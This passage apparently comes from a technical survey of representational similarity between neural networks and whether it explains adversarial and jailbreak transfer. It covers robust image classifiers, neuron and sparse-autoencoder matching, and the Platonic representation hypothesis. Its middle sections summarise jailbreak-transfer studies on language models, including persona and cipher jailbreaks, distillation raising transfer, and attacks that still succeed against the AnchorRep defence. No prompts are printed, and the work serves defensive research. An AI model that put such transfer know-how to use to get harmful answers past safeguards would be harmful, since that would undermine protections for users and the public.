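The original result therefore wasn't an artefact of CKA, but on ordinary images it depended on the dataset. The ImageNet-100 test could easily have missed a moderate trend, because four architectures give only six pairs at each level of robustness. CIFAR-10 had 21 pairs, but the range of accuracy widened from 81 to 94% with ordinary training to 57 to 86% at $\varepsilon = 1$, which may have hidden some convergence.

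Research on whether larger models converge shows a similar contrast between measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a study by Gröger and colleagues that corrected similarity scores for chance agreement. After the correction, the upward trends with model size largely disappeared for CKA and Procrustes distance but remained for nearest-neighbour measures. An image's nearest neighbours may therefore be more widely shared across networks than the overall layout of their representations.

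Scores on inverted images also need careful interpretation, because robustness changes what the images contain. Klabunde and colleagues started from photographs, and the images inverted through ordinary networks still looked almost exactly like them. These are in effect adversarial examples, so a low score mainly means that an attack on the penultimate layer failed to transfer. Images from robust networks visibly contained parts of the reference image, such as a fish's fins, which many other classifiers could use, so some of the increase in scores with robustness is unsurprising. But recognizable content can't explain all of it, because in Nanda and colleagues' test on images from a robust network, an ordinary network scored only 0.51, while another robust network scored over 0.9.

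#### Similar representations, different predictions

If robust networks were nearly interchangeable, they should also make the same predictions. Klabunde and colleagues found that as robustness rose, networks' predictions agreed less on ordinary images but more on inverted images.

Part of the fall in agreement reflects lower accuracy. If two networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to more than 1, they must agree on at least $a+b-1$ of the images and can agree on at most $1-|a-b|$. For the ResNet-50 and a wider version of it on ImageNet-1k, the possible range was 53 to 99% with ordinary training and 30 to 96% at $\varepsilon = 3$. A fall in their agreement from 80 to 70% would therefore be a slight rise relative to the possible range. Klabunde and colleagues found that average agreement rose relative to this range, but they caution that the lower limit describes an unlikely case.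 Agreement also remained well below the upper limit, so differences in accuracy between the networks didn't force it down.

They next checked whether robust networks made different predictions for the images they represented differently. For ImageNet-1k networks trained at $\varepsilon = 3$, the three global measures instead gave higher similarity for images on which the predictions differed. Nearest-neighbour overlap was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

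To test the remaining possibility, the final classifier layer, Klabunde and colleagues kept the robust representations but replaced the original classifiers with new linear ones trained on ordinary ImageNet images. The new classifiers were less accurate and lost some robustness, but they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers of either robust or ordinary networks did, except in pairs that included the ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. The robust representations therefore contained enough common information for greater agreement, but the original classifiers hadn't used it. Agreement on labels is still a weak test of shared features, because different features can lead to the same label.

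#### What remains of the claim

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that adversarial training makes networks more alike in which image changes they ignore. This held on all three datasets in the re-test and in separate experiments by Nanda and colleagues. The broader claim that robust networks are similar regardless of the exact training conditions doesn't hold, because their predictions diverge and their representations of ordinary images become reliably more similar by every measure only on ImageNet-1k.

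Robust networks share invariances only on average. Nanda and colleagues searched for images that one network represents like the reference image but another represents as differently as possible. On these images, the shared-invariance score fell below 0.1 for both robust and ordinary pairs. The score also depends on how the networks were made robust. Three methods of robust training produced ResNet-18s with similar accuracy and robustness, but most pairings of the methods scored only about 0.5.

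Networks may also become more similar by losing features instead of learning the same new ones. In the extreme case, a network that responded identically to every image would ignore everything that any other network ignores. Robust networks are far from that extreme, but the ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-1k fell from 70% to 53% as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 3. Cianfarani and colleagues also found that distant layers within a robust network are unusually similar, as if the network had less capacity for its task. Two robust networks could match closely because each computes less, which would make a robust network a poor guide to the features it lacks but ordinary networks have.

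## Experiments that make two models more or less alike

Adversarial training changes the similarity between two networks only as a side effect, and it also smooths the loss. In three other studies, researchers tried to change similarity directly and then measured how transfer changed. These experiments give stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, but only if the training doesn't change anything else that affects transfer.

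### Decorrelating two image classifiers

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that attacks transfer because different networks extract almost the same features, up to a linear map and a constant shift. They first trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST, with an extra loss term that kept the two sets of weights a chosen distance apart. This distance did not affect transfer, and at every distance a late layer of one network was close to a linear function of the same layer in the other, even on attacked images.

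They then trained new pairs with a penalty on that linear relationship. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two networks' activation matrices for the same batch of images. A linear regression predicts $Z_2$ from $Z_1$, and the share of the variation it explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the squared variation of $Z_2$ around its mean, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part that the regression fails to predict. The penalty is

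$$\mathcal{L}_R = \log(SS_{\text{total}} + c) - \log(SS_{\text{res}} + c),$$

where $c = 0.001$ keeps the calculation stable. Apart from $c$, this equals $-\log(1-R^2)$, which is zero when the regression explains nothing and grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1. Both networks train together on the sum of their classification losses plus $0.05\,\mathcal{L}_R$. Each batch must contain more images than the layer has units, to avoid the meaningless perfect fits described earlier.

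The penalty weakened the relationship without removing it. When Wiedeman and Wang reduced each network's activations to their largest principal component, $R^2$ was 0.991 for an ordinary pair and 0.605 for a decorrelated one. Accuracy changed little, rising from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and falling from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones.

They measured transfer by counting how many of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled the other. They used single-step and iterative attacks at four perturbation budgets, from 0.05 to 0.2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Transfer was considerably lower between decorrelated networks of both designs, although the rates are given only in graphs. The difference shrank as the perturbations grew. That fits the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues, in which weak alignment between networks was enough for large perturbations to transfer.

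This experiment holds the architecture, data and task constant, which the correlation studies could not do. But a low $R^2$ doesn't by itself mean that two networks have different features. Suppose the second network has ten features, each with a variance of 1, and the first network predicts all of them perfectly. If the second network adds unrelated activity with a variance of 10, $R^2$ falls from 1 to 0.5. If its later layers don't use that activity, attacks would still transfer as well as before. In the experiment transfer fell, so the penalty must have changed something that affects the networks' outputs.

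The penalty may have reduced transfer between the two networks by making both harder to fool, without any loss of shared features. Testing each decorrelated network against an ordinary third network would help to settle this. If transfer to and from the third network stayed high, the reduction would be specific to the pair. Wiedeman and Wang measured transfer only within pairs.

They also continued training some pairs with DVERGE, an existing method that makes the networks in a group vulnerable to different perturbations. Afterward, attacks transferred less within pairs that had started out decorrelated than within ordinary pairs. This suggests that the penalty had already separated some of the features that attacks exploit.

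Wiedeman and Wang also built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two separate bottlenecks between a shared encoder and a shared decoder. They applied the same penalty between the bottlenecks and attacked both paths at once. Some attacked digits came out wrong through one bottleneck and right through the other. Each path had six layers, and as the number of unshared layers rose from two to four to six, at least one of the two reconstructions was right more often. Wiedeman and Wang attribute this to the fact that a perturbation that takes effect in a shared layer reaches both paths. Feature disruption attacks are supposed to work the same way, but these two paths share weights, whereas independently trained networks could share at most what their weights compute.

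### Transfer among twenty language models

The other two studies are about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. These attacks alter text, often changing its meaning, and the attackers did not optimize them to disrupt a middle layer, so the results apply to feature disruption attacks on image classifiers only by analogy.

Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), a preprint that became the 2026 conference paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each from every model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They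 measured a prompt's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted it as successful on the target model if at least one of that model's answers scored 0.5 or higher.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they used the AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC compares prompts given to the same target, a fragile target doesn't automatically get a high score. But some jailbreaks may work on most models and others on almost none, which would raise the AUROC for every pair, however different the models were.

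The similarity measure was the overlap between each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in one model and in the other, across 10,000 harmless prompts. Harmless prompts keep the models' refusal behaviour from influencing the score. In the preprint's results, jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, but they sometimes transferred strongly between dissimilar ones. High similarity therefore looks sufficient but not necessary for transfer among these models. Jailbreaks that work on almost any model could explain the strong transfer between dissimilar ones.

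The 380 pairs provide only 190 distinct points, because Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions and the overlap is the same in both. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The researchers also took the activations from four fifths of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably be weaker for new models.

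The conference version adds that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Differences in ability could produce the same pattern, since a cipher can't mislead a model that can't read it.

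#### Training one model on another's answers

Angell and colleagues then made two models more similar by distillation, training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. They used the student as the source model and the teacher as the target. Gupta and colleagues had found that activation perturbations transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base, which were alike from the start. Angell and colleagues used a student and teacher from different developers.

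Each student model was trained on its teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, the researchers mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals. They used none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, their overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In two other pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training.

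Transfer to the teacher rose in all three pairs, both for the original set of jailbreaks and for new ones built on the student. The preprint calls the effect of similarity causal, while the conference abstract says more cautiously that raising similarity "systematically increases transfer".

The result for the original jailbreaks is weaker evidence of increased similarity than it seems. The prompts and the teacher stay the same, so the teacher's answers do too. The transfer score is the teacher's average over the prompts that are strong on the student, so it can rise only if the set of strong prompts changes. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would remain in that set, and the average would rise even if the models had become no more alike. New jailbreaks built on the student are better evidence because the prompts themselves are different, though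 the researchers filtered these by strength too.

Distillation also changes much more than the geometry of one layer. It trains the student to answer as the teacher does, which could help attacks transfer regardless of what happens in the middle layers. A useful control would train the same student on answers from an unrelated third model. If transfer to the original teacher rose as much as before, similarity to that teacher couldn't be the reason.

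Angell and colleagues found that distillation within a family, such as from a larger Llama 3 model to a smaller one, hardly changed similarity. It would be worth knowing whether transfer also stayed the same in that case. They acknowledge that the increases in transfer and similarity did not match in the main experiment, probably because they measured similarity at one layer while transfer depends on the whole model. The prompts used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the training instructions, so similarity may have risen less on unfamiliar text.

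### Correlations with opposite signs

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found that more similar language models tended to show more transfer if they came from the same family, but less if they came from different families. They compared 13 models: six from the Mistral family, five from the Llama family, and a third group of Qwen and Yi. They measured similarity in the middle layer on harmful prompts and averaged transfer over both directions for each pair.

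| Measure | Rank correlation within families (26 pairs) | Rank correlation between families (52 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained by linear regression | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Similarity in separating harmful from harmless prompts | +0.57 | −0.30 |

RSA lists the distances between all pairs of prompts in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists.

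The +0.91 correlation depends partly on which models the researchers included. They left out Hermes-2, a Mistral-family model, because attacks built on it transferred well to its relatives but attacks built on its relatives did not transfer well to it. With Hermes-2 included, the correlation is +0.78. They also assigned some models to families by how similar their representations were instead of by ancestry.

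The published transfer rates for individual pairs suggest why the sign changes. These are the averages by family:

| Source models | Target models | Similarity (RSA) | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | Mistral family | 0.80 to 1.00 | 48% |
| Llama family, Qwen and Yi | Mistral family | 0.08 to 0.14 | 44% |
| Llama family | Llama family | 0.74 to 0.93 | 8% |
| Qwen and Yi | Llama family | 0.72 to 0.84 | 9% |
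| Mistral family | Llama family | 0.08 to 0.14 | 9% |

Mistral models are easy targets for almost any source, while most Llama models are hard targets. The Mistral models are also nearly identical to one another, with CKA scores that all round to 1.00, while scores within the Llama family go down to 0.92. The most similar within-family pairs therefore also have the most transfer, and every Mistral pair has more than any pair within another family. A score that recorded only whether a pair belonged to the Mistral family would have a rank correlation of 0.86 with transfer.

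Between families, the same difference in fragility has the opposite effect, so greater similarity goes with less transfer. The Llama family resembles Qwen and Yi, but transfer between Llama and those families averages only 8% over both directions. The Mistral family resembles none of them, yet pairs of a Mistral model and a model from another family average 27%, because the Mistral model is so easy to attack.

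Holding the target family fixed removes most of this effect. Attacks on Mistral models succeeded 48% of the time when they came from other Mistral models and 44% when they came from very different models. Attacks on Llama models did no better when they came from within the family than from outside it. Similarity may still matter when two models are almost the same. Attacks between Starling and OpenChat, two Mistral models whose RSA score rounds to 1.00, succeeded 73% of the time in one direction and 78% in the other, while attacks from any other model succeeded at most 58% of the time on either.

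### Pushing a model away from an anchor

Wertheizer and colleagues took the correlation within families as a sign that shared geometry carries attacks from one model to another. AnchorRep, their defence, tries to break that geometry by lowering linear CKA between the defended model and a fixed second model, the anchor. It trains a small add-on to the defended model's weights with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathrm{CKA} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + w_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stay}} + w_4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + w_5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

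The CKA term usually covers only harmful prompts and always uses the middle layer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ moves the representations of harmful prompts in a direction associated with refusing. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stay}}$ keeps all representations near their original values, especially for harmless prompts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$ preserves the model's answers to harmless and borderline prompts. The optional $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ trains the model directly on written refusals.

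Training used 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks. The researchers then tested each defended model on about 2,000 jailbreaks built on 20 source models and checked the results by hand.

| Defended model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36.0% | 1.1% |
| Vicuna | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The drop in attack success against Mistral is large, but nearly all the attacks failed against the other four models to begin with, so their results provide little evidence about the mechanism. On a separate set of harmful requests, success against Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, while success against Qwen rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

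#### Does lower similarity explain the fall?

Wertheizer and colleagues studied the role of repulsion by training Mistral with four different weights on the CKA term while keeping the weights on the other terms fixed. The last column shows the change in how often the model refused safe prompts that look harmful.

| Weight on CKA | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Transfer | Change in needless refusals (percentage points) |
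|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32 |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49 |

With no repulsion, none of the jailbreaks transferred, so the other losses were enough to stop them. This is unsurprising, since two of those losses train the model to refuse. Across the four versions, CKA with the anchor varied almost threefold while transfer stayed close to zero. At the chosen weight, repulsion reduced needless refusals. Wertheizer and colleagues call this effect containment, but they also describe repulsion as the core security mechanism, which these results don't support.

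They report that repulsion alone also brings attack success close to zero, but garbles the model's ordinary answers when it is strong enough for full protection. They give no figure for the garbling, and the run they cite as evidence is the one without repulsion, in which only 0.1% of answers were garbled. A model that produces gibberish can't give a useful harmful answer, however similar it is to other models, so their scoring counts garbled answers as failed attacks. This result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

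Three existing defences that don't use an anchor also reduced transfer to Mistral to between 1.0 and 1.9%. They did more damage, garbling 10 to 34% of Mistral's answers to safe prompts, but they show that stopping transfer doesn't require training one model away from another.

If repulsion works by removing geometry shared with the anchor, attacks built on the anchor should weaken most. For Mistral, the anchor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet the success rates of attacks from all 20 sources fell to 3% or less. These rates are too close to zero to tell whether the anchor's attacks weakened more than the rest. Anchors from other families generally worked best, although they shared less geometry with the defended model that could be removed. Even an unmodified copy of the defended model could serve as the anchor. Moving the representations of harmful prompts may matter more than which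 model they move away from.

The correlation between anchor similarity and protection also changes sign when the training configurations are grouped by family. Across all 355 configurations, less similar anchors went with larger reductions in attack success (rank correlation 0.39 in magnitude). Within families, more similar anchors went with larger reductions (correlation 0.50). Wertheizer and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox and suggest that a more similar anchor gives the CKA loss a more useful gradient.

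It is also unclear what the CKA term measures during training, because each batch contains only four prompts. By the earlier approximation for noise, two unrelated layers with 4,096 units would score about 0.999 on four inputs. To lower the score, the model therefore has to arrange the four prompts in a markedly different pattern from the anchor's, because making its representations unrelated to the anchor's isn't enough.

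#### Attacks that still worked

The researchers also tested five kinds of attack built directly on the defended models. On Mistral, the success rate of one kind fell from 76% to 2%, but the other four still succeeded 40 to 66% of the time. One of those four, which recasts the meaning of a request, stayed at 58%. Attacks on the vectors that encode a prompt's words still succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna and 86% on Qwen.

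The attacker built the attack on the defended model itself, so lower similarity to a source model can't explain the fall from 76% to 2%. AnchorRep must have made Mistral less fragile, which would reduce transfer from every source.

But fragility doesn't explain everything. When the kind of attack used in the transfer tests was built directly on Mistral, its success rate fell from 76% on the original model to 40% on the defended version, while the success rate of transferred attacks fell much further, from 36% to 1.1%. The defended Mistral's remaining weaknesses therefore seem to be ones that attacks built on other models rarely exploit. This is the best evidence in the study that the training made vulnerabilities less shared, but it doesn't show that the CKA term was responsible. Direct attacks on the version trained without that term would show whether it has the same pattern.

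## What interpretability research finds about shared features

Interpretability researchers look directly for particular features that two networks share, which the transfer experiments do not identify. They run the same ordinary inputs through both networks and search for units or directions that respond alike. They find few matching units, but more similarity when they compare groups of units or how each network represents inputs relative to one another.

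### Matching units one by one

In the 2015 study of convergent learning, Li and colleagues also tried a stricter pairing than the best-correlation search described earlier, which let several units share a partner. They gave every unit a partner of its own, choosing the assignment $\pi$ that maximizes the total correlation,

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \mathrm{corr}\big(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of units in the two networks. For most well-matched units, both methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and the other five, which would leave the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

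The best pairs of units were nearly identical, while the worst in the first layer had correlations of about 0.3. Measuring mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best pairs in that layer unchanged. So the split between units that recur and units that don't isn't caused by using linear correlation.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models, including classifiers, image generators and networks trained without labels. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most correlated units, with correlation measured across images and positions within them. After the researchers grouped near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, such as contours, noses and the colour red, which is few for networks with thousands of channels. The researchers also generated images that activated a single matched pair.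 These images showed that one pair responded to red, although the photographs might have suggested hats. This method partly addresses the problem of features that occur together.

For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). For each unit $i$ in one copy, they calculated

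$$e_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with unit $j$ of another copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation after an approximately random rotation of that copy's layers. A unit counted as universal if $e_i$ was above 0.5. Only about 1.3% of the units in the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% of those in the small one qualified. The universal units were usually easy to interpret. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma.

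The baseline makes this test demanding because a unit with a correlation of 0.8 fails if some direction in the rotated layer reaches 0.4. The low percentages therefore mean that few individual units stand out from arbitrary directions. The other copies may still hold the same information. These percentages also aren't comparable to the 2015 ones, which used a threshold of 0.5 without a baseline.

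#### Larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted pairs of units that were each other's best match. They compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. In both, the number of matches grew roughly as $N^{0.5}$ to $N^{0.7}$, where $N$ is the number of units. $N$ rose about fiftyfold across the language models, so the number of matches rose about 7 to 15 times, but matches as a share of all units fell to between a seventh and a third of the original value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

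To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues suppose that a network has many features of decreasing importance, with the $r$-th worth $r^{-\beta}$, and a limited capacity for separating them. If $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single unit represents feature $r$, the network solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

The solution is $s_r = (r_0/r)^{\beta} - 1$ for features more important than a cutoff $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The total capacity used is proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$, so the number of cleanly represented features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

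This model assumes that the networks have the same features and differ only in how they mix the less important ones. It therefore can't be evidence for universality, but it shows that universality is compatible with a falling share of matched units. It also explains how attacks can transfer well between networks with few matching units, since an attack can work through any direction that later layers use.

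Correlation on one set of inputs might also pair units that only seem alike. Dravid and colleagues took a matched unit that responded to JavaScript and used it to pick out JavaScript functions in a separate collection of code in several languages. It recovered nearly all of them, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, hardly better than random selection. This is one favourable example, but it suggests a matched unit can represent a very specific feature.

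### Sparse autoencoders

If networks spread features over many units, researchers need to compare directions. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$, called a latent, is a candidate feature and has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, in the hope that each latent will represent a single property of the input.

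Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features when only their random seeds differ. They trained the autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, then paired latents one to one across autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity between their directions. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared.

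Both autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same network, so both could have found any features the layer really has. Even two identical networks could therefore appear to share only 30% of their features. If a comparison between different networks gave 25%, most of the apparent difference could come from the autoencoders. Researchers need to compare agreement between networks with agreement between autoencoders trained separately on one network.

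The result also weakens the argument for treating some directions as a network's real features. If the directions an autoencoder finds change with its random seed, finding them is no reason to single them out. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the autoencoder's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

A convincing description doesn't show that a latent is one of them either. Some latents that appeared in only one autoencoder had accurate descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many cases, another model could describe those latents about as accurately as latents from trained networks. But the random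 networks' latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Two networks might therefore appear to share simple features that neither has learned, because the features come from the text itself.

#### Which features recur

Later experiments show how much figures like the 30% for Llama 3 depend on the autoencoder, so the 30% is not a fixed property of Llama 3 or of language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) varied the amount of training data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, November 2026)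 varied the number of latents that could be active at once.

| Network | Autoencoders compared | Latents that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | different seeds, 131,000 latents | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | two seeds, 32,768 latents | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 96 seeds, 64 latents active at once | 75% on average |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
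| Pythia 70M | three seeds, 64 latents active at once | 64% |
| Pythia 70M | three seeds, 256 latents active at once | 3% |

The matching rules differ between studies, so only rows for the same network are directly comparable. In Pythia 70M, raising one setting reduced the share of latents that recurred from 64% to 3%. At the higher setting, most latents hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest recurred. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on little data could reconstruct activations almost as well as the 500-million-token version while sharing few latents with it. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found reproducible features.

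Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Runs with a low overlap can therefore still share the features that matter most to the model's predictions.

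The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they covered similar subspaces in different runs. This resembles the example in which one layer computes $u$ and $v$ and another computes $u+v$ and $u-v$. Some of this overlap would arise by chance, because the unstable latents' effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, and two random subspaces of that size would capture about 60% of each other's variance. But a classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one run worked nearly as well on another, so instability does occur in similar places across runs.

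Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder was the best single predictor of whether it would recur. They had expected isolated directions to recur most, because a latent in a crowded region could settle on any of several similar directions. Crowding could have made false matches easier, so they compared when the latents fired. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had at most 0.03. The autoencoders saw the data in the same order, which probably made matches easier to find.

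### Comparing whole feature spaces

Two networks could have different lists of features but arrange related ones in the same way. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired latents by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. They then used measures that ignore rotation to compare the geometry of the two sets of decoder directions, including RSA, which they applied to the distances between latents.

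Lan and colleagues found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, much higher than when they paired the latents at random. Groups of latents for a single subject, such as emotions, were also arranged similarly across models. This fits the finding that a rotation can map many steering vectors from one language model to another.

The researchers removed pairs of latents that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces and kept only pairs with a shared keyword among their five most activating tokens, so the similarity of the remaining pairs doesn't measure how much of each network is shared. Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat, since words with related meanings occur in similar contexts in any large body of text. The main comparisons were between closely related models, such as two sizes of Pythia, or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which may be more alike than models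 from unrelated developers.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models become more alike as they grow because they approach a common statistical model of the world. For their best-known evidence, they gave images to vision models and matching text to language models, and found that better language models had representations of the text that were more similar to the vision models' representations of the images. The hypothesis is about whole representations, so it could be true even if no individual units matched.

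The main criticism, made by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is that larger models can score higher because of their width and depth. Larger models have wider layers, and width raises CKA when there are few inputs. The comparison used 1,024 image–text pairs and layers with up to eight times that many units. By the approximation used earlier for noise, two unrelated layers of that width would score about 0.89. Larger models also have more layers, and the original method reported the highest score among all pairs of layers. That score rises with the number of pairs, even if every similarity is due to chance.

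Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that images no longer corresponded to their text. They applied the same shuffle to every layer, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\Big).$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4, and zero if $\tau$ is above 0.5. The table gives the correlation between the language models' similarity to vision models and their performance ranking.

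| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the layer. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 1%. But the distances to the neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the narrower hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

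They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. A defender of the hypothesis can add that 0.45 still shows a trend, though a weaker one, and that a small real similarity is hard to detect when the chance level is high. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes that nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so the contrast alone doesn't show which difference matters. The study therefore compares relations and distances at both scales.

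Gröger and colleagues' main tests also compare vision with language, so they do not show whether two language models, or two image classifiers, share a global geometry. The rotation experiments give some evidence that language models do. Agreement about neighbours is in any case limited evidence about attacks, because an image's ten nearest neighbours are all other photographs. Two networks can represent the same photographs as similar and still respond differently to a faint perturbation that makes an image resemble none of them. If convergence does extend to such perturbations, attacks should transfer better between large networks than between small ones after a correction for fragility. These studies did not test that prediction.

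### Joining feature matching to attacks

Feature matching identifies a possible counterpart in one network for a particular feature in another, but it usually relies on correlations over ordinary inputs. It can therefore match a feature for fur with one for dogs' bodies, because the two often appear together. A transfer attack changes the input in a way that ordinary data do not, and if it succeeds, the change affects both networks. But the result is usually a misclassification, which many different internal changes could cause.

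*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that matched latents need to be tested by intervention because an autoencoder's latent can point in exactly the right direction and still never activate when the feature is present. The study therefore switches off matched latents in a toy model and measures whether the corresponding output changes more than other outputs. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark that also intervenes, by removing or substituting latents matched between autoencoders. Neither intervention changes the input to test two independently trained networks.

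An experiment could join the two approaches by disrupting one feature in the source model and measuring its partner in the target model. The researcher would first match features on ordinary images, then attack feature $i$ on new images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le b}\ \frac{a_i(x+\delta)-a_i(x)}{\sigma_i} - \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\frac{a_j(x+\delta)-a_j(x)}{\sigma_j}\Big)^2.$$

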